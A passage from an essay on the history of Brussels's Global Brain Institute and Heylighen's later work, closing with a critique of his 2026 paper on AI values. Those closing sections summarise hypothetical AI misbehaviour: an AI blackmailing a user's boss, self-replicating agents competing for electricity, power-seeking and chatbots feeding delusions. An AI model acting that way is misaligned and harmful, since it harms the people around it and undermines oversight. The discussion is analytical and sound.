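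Peters concentrated on undersea cables, which he said carried 99 per cent of Internet data traffic. Close to 400 were in use. Over the previous five years, the number partly owned by Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon had risen eightfold, and the Chinese company Huawei was laying many more. Peters argued that whoever owned the cables would govern the Internet, and that competition law might be too weak to prevent it.

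The objection is too broad if it means the Brussels group ignored corporate power. Heylighen had told Goertzel in a 2011 interview on the IEET website that commercial secrecy was a major obstacle to a global brain. He said nobody outside Google or Amazon could tell whether their rankings served users or the companies. In the offer network paper, written for the same journal as the special issue, he criticised Uber, Facebook, Apple and Airbnb for taking a share of the profits, locking in their users and resisting links with rival systems. Peters cites the introduction to the special issue but not this paper.

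In Lessig's terms, though, Heylighen was writing about code. He expected an open protocol to displace the platforms, as the Internet's protocol had displaced the separate computer networks of the 1980s. The comparison does not apply to cables, because anyone can adopt a free protocol, but somebody has to pay for a cable across an ocean and can then decide who uses it and at what price.

*Living Cognitive Society*, Veitas and Weinbaum's paper on how a changing society might govern itself, leaves the same gap. They regard hierarchies as temporary islands of stability in an increasingly fluid society, and they look to coordination between many independent groups. If a handful of companies kept control of the cables for decades, they would form a much more durable hierarchy, and all of that coordination would depend on it.

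Heylighen's argument for abundance has the same problem. Following the economic writer Jeremy Rifkin, he expected goods to become almost free once investors had recovered the cost of the robots, printers and solar panels that made them. He saw that investors would take most of the gains in the meantime, and suggested taxes and community service to spread them more widely. But his offer network would still run over cables that someone owned, and he did not explain how it would stay open and free if the owners wanted to charge for it.

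## What became of the institute after its first years

The Global Brain Institute was still running in June 2018. After that, the Brussels researchers mostly stopped mentioning it when they wrote about themselves, although they continued to work on the same subject. No notice of its closure has been found.

### The last traces

The institute's share in the seminar series shrank first. In 2013 ECCO and the GBI issued joint invitations. The notice for Heylighen's seminar on offer networks on 29 April 2016 was for the twelfth season of ECCO's series alone, although Heylighen still listed both groups as his affiliation. Another ECCO notice, sent before mid-June, linked to an "ECCO/GBI calendar", but Busseniers, by then the coordinator, signed it only for ECCO. These are the latest known seminar notices that mention the institute. The latest known acknowledgement of funding from the institute,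 in *Living Cognitive Society*, dates from February 2016.

According to CLEA's profile *Em M. Lenartowicz*, the co-editor of the 2017 special issue was managing director of "our Global Brain Institute" from 2015 to 2018. She then designed the School of Thinking, a postgraduate programme at the VUB, and became its first director. She has no known successor at the GBI. Heylighen still described himself as the institute's director on his home page of 7 June 2018.

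His current page at CLEA reuses much of that text, but he now calls himself research director of CLEA and ECCO and leaves out the GBI. He probably removed the name on purpose, since he kept most of the surrounding text. He also changed "global brain" to "'global brain' or noosphere" in the description of his research. The new version dates from 2024 or later, because he became research director that year.

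Other pages leave it unclear whether the institute still exists. CLEA's *global brain and the future information society* describes its creation in the past tense, which would be normal either way. The latest of the representative publications listed there is from 2020. Peters used the present tense for the GBI in his 2019 editorial, but he was relying on its website. The World Economic Forum still lists the institute on a page with a 2026 copyright line, but that date may have updated automatically.

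Vidal is a better source because he worked there. His home page still lists the GBI among his affiliations, and he must have edited the page after 2022, since it mentions a research stay in Berkeley in 2022–2023. He may consider the institute still active, or he may just not have removed an old entry.

The GBI most likely stopped working as a distinct unit between mid-2018 and 2024 without being formally dissolved. If it was only a funded programme within ECCO, there may have been nothing to dissolve. It is unknown whether the Milner money had run out by then, and the staff's move to other projects could explain the change equally well.

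### Last's book

The 2020 publication on CLEA's list is Cadell Last's *Global Brain Singularity*, which the P2P Foundation describes as both a book and a doctoral thesis at the VUB. It is about a possible future "metasystem" that would give human civilisation a higher level of order. Last begins with the history of the universe, then turns to human societies. He argues that global civilisation needs a commons, resources that people hold and manage together, and that this would transform politics, economics and people's inner lives. The final part is about the division between subject and object, which he considers essential to understanding what a singularity would mean for the people observing it.

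The book is very different from the mathematical model the institute had planned. A blurb-style summary on the P2P Foundation's site calls it a "logical meditation" and recommends it to historians, philosophers and social scientists, without mentioning any simulation or data.

### The Human Energy project

Most of the later work on the global brain went into the Human Energy project, an international effort to explain the noosphere and give people a sense of purpose through it. The Kacyra Family Foundation set up the organisation behind the project in 2018, according to a press release reposted by Journal of Cyber Policy, *Scientific Multimedia Non-Profit, Human Energy Celebrates the 100th Anniversary of the Discovery*. CLEA says the same foundation funds the project but does not state how much of the money reaches Brussels.

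CLEA's task is to provide a scientific foundation for a theory of the noosphere. It describes this work as a continuation of its research on the global brain. Heylighen sits on the project's four-member scientific board with the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, Brian Swimme and the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson. Lenartowicz also studied the global brain and collective consciousness in Heylighen's team, and Human Energy devoted a podcast episode to her research.

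The project's central narrative is the "Third Story of the Universe". The first story is religion and myth, and the second is a scientific picture of a universe without purpose. In the third, evolution leads towards greater complexity, and humanity is now joining into a planetary superorganism. Heylighen, De Bruycker and colleagues write in *Glossary of concepts related to Evolutionary Worldviews, Noosphere and Human Energy* that the framework should counter "meaninglessness, anxiety and despair" with a positive narrative based on science. This is a different aim from finding out whether a global brain exists, and researchers who have promised a hopeful story will find it awkward to report that the network is making people less intelligent or isn't integrating at all.

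Some of the research questions are more specific. P2P Foundation's *Human Energy Research Project on the Global Brain and the Noosphere* describes two studies. Michael Jacob's team compares how a brain makes decisions with how societies make them. Heylighen's team takes two theories of the brain and looks for their equivalents in the noosphere:

- In global neuronal workspace theory, a message becomes conscious when the brain amplifies it and broadcasts it to many regions, which then fall into step. Heylighen's team suggests that something similar may happen when a message spreads through the media.
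- In predictive processing theory, understanding comes from a match between what the senses report and what the brain expected. A planetary equivalent would have to match observations with expectations about broad, slow problems such as climate change.

One difficulty with the comparison is that a false rumour can also spread everywhere and synchronise people's attention, so broadcasting alone doesn't show that a society understands anything. The second theory might provide a test of understanding if someone could measure how well a society's expectations match events. No results from either study have been found.

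The project's public events are better documented. In November 2023 CLEA helped to organise a three-day conference at the University of California, Berkeley, for the centenary of the noosphere. CLEA says about half a dozen speakers had links to it. The programme also included Goertzel and Bollen, who collaborated with Heylighen in the 1990s. A second conference, on the noosphere and the Global South, followed in December 2024.

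The School of Thinking scheduled a "Noosphere Lab" at the VUB for 26 June 2026, co-sponsored by Human Energy. Heylighen's topic was stigmergy, in which people coordinate by leaving traces in a shared medium for others to build on. About thirty participants were then to write a story together in a shared online document, and then an encyclopaedia entry on the power of collective thinking. Unlike the word-association experiments of the 1990s, the programme published by CLEA does not include any measure of how well the group thinks or whether it does better than one good writer.

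### A larger centre with wider interests

In 2024 CLEA merged with the VUB's Centre for Logic and Philosophy of Science, and the combined group kept CLEA's name. Jean Paul Van Bendegem had founded the logic centre in 1998, and its members mainly studied how mathematicians work in practice and the history of early modern science, especially Newton. According to CLEA, Karen François became general director of the merged group, and Heylighen, who had headed the old CLEA, became research director.

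The global brain is now a small part of CLEA's broad programme. *All events (since 2021)* lists a three-day meeting on mathematical knowledge in February 2026 and an August workshop on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Several events that autumn dealt with how order and goals arise in matter, including a seminar on computing with chemical reactions and a workshop on agency in living systems.

Vidal's seminar on 9 October, "The Planetary Cooperation Barrier", was the closest to the GBI's old programme. He argued that a deadlock prevents the Earth's geological, biological, cultural and institutional systems from joining into one cooperative whole. Breaking it would require states to accept limits on their sovereignty, different rewards for cooperating, and someone able to enforce the rules. Vidal examined the International Monetary Fund and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects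 the ozone layer, as precedents.

Heylighen had usually trusted self-organisation more, as in the challenge propagation model. Vidal's proposal starts from cases where self-organisation fails because each party does better by holding out, and comes closer to the political questions that Peters found missing.

CLEA also began a seminar series called "AI and Values", which Heylighen opened on 14 March 2025 by asking what generative AI "wants". In June the CLEA researcher Shima Beigi spoke on "the fiction of values" and the hidden dynamics of AI ethics. In October Deniz Sarikaya discussed which categories developers should control when they assemble large training datasets.

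### Heylighen on AI

Heylighen regards today's AI as a product of collective intelligence. In the Hunger for Wholeness interview *Why AI Optimism and Our Values can Synergize with Francis Heylighen*, he called AI a "spokesperson for the noosphere" because it has absorbed texts by millions of people and can combine their knowledge. He hoped that people would leave repetitive work to AI and concentrate on adding something new. His claim in the interview that AI "can only repeat" what people have put in is no longer tenable. In an August 2026 paper, he himself acknowledges AI's impressive results in proving and disproving mathematical conjectures, and a new proof is more than repetition.

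*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is Heylighen's fullest statement on the subject. He is the paper's only author and gives CLEA as his only affiliation. The paper grew out of a talk in the "AI and Values" series. In it, he argues that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no drive of their own to dominate or exterminate humanity.

An organism must keep rebuilding itself, a process biologists call autopoiesis, or it dies. Natural selection has therefore given it many internal checks that steer it away from danger before the danger kills it. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that may be poisonous. Heylighen traces the origin of values to these checks, which Campbell called "vicarious selectors". Competition for scarce resources also produced selfishness and the desire for power.

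An LLM has no such history. It does not maintain itself and would stop if the electricity failed. Developers and users select it for usefulness, so Heylighen expects it to be too eager to please rather than domineering. He considers this eagerness dangerous too, since chatbots have encouraged some users' delusions. He also concludes that LLMs cannot suffer, because nothing that happens in a conversation threatens or supports their existence. This conclusion depends on his premise that feeling requires a vulnerable, self-maintaining body. Anyone who thinks the right kind of information processing is enough for feeling will reject that premise.

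Heylighen then discusses two ideas behind many warnings about AI. The orthogonality thesis is that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the expectation that capable systems with very different goals would all seek power, resources and their own survival. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example, a superintelligent AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips.

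Heylighen replies that no system could pursue one goal in this way, because it would have too many possibilities to examine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible 500-word answers is

10,000^500 = 10^2000

This is far more than any computer could check. Organisms manage by using their values to judge what is relevant. LLMs can also manage because they have learned from human texts which continuations are plausible, and Heylighen argues that they acquire human values along with that knowledge. An LLM's design for a paperclip factory would not use people as raw material, since almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

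The calculation rules out a perfect plan, but a system could be dangerous without one. Roman emperors seized power without examining every possible course of action, and Heylighen uses such struggles as examples of the human desire for dominance. Human texts are also full of conquest and deceit, so a system that learns from them learns both how these work and that most people condemn them.

Heylighen's own paper describes how an AI trying to save its user's job might search for incriminating information and blackmail the user's boss. It would need only a goal and an effective means, not a selfish drive. Heylighen expects better training and safeguards to prevent this, and notes that developers can monitor and retrain LLMs more easily than people. Safety then depends on how well those measures work, which the evolutionary argument cannot guarantee.

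The one large exception to his optimism is AI agents that can replicate. If agents could copy themselves with variations, selection would favour the copies that spread best, whether or not they were useful to anyone. These copies might then compete with people for electricity, so he advises against giving AI agents that ability.

At the end of the paper, Heylighen returns to the global brain. As in 2014, he considers it more likely than a single AI that improves itself until it can solve any problem, because understanding the world requires contact with it through people and instruments as well as computation. But he now describes people and AI systems that compensate for each other's limitations, without the godlike attributes he gave the global brain in his 2015 keynote.

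He now argues that more computing power brings diminishing returns because societies, markets and the weather are inherently uncertain. This also counts against his earlier forecast that a planetary network would become practically omniscient. Such a network could gather more observations than a single AI system, but it could not remove that uncertainty. He has also become more cautious about whether the network will be good, and writes only that people and AI will cooperate better the more closely their values align.
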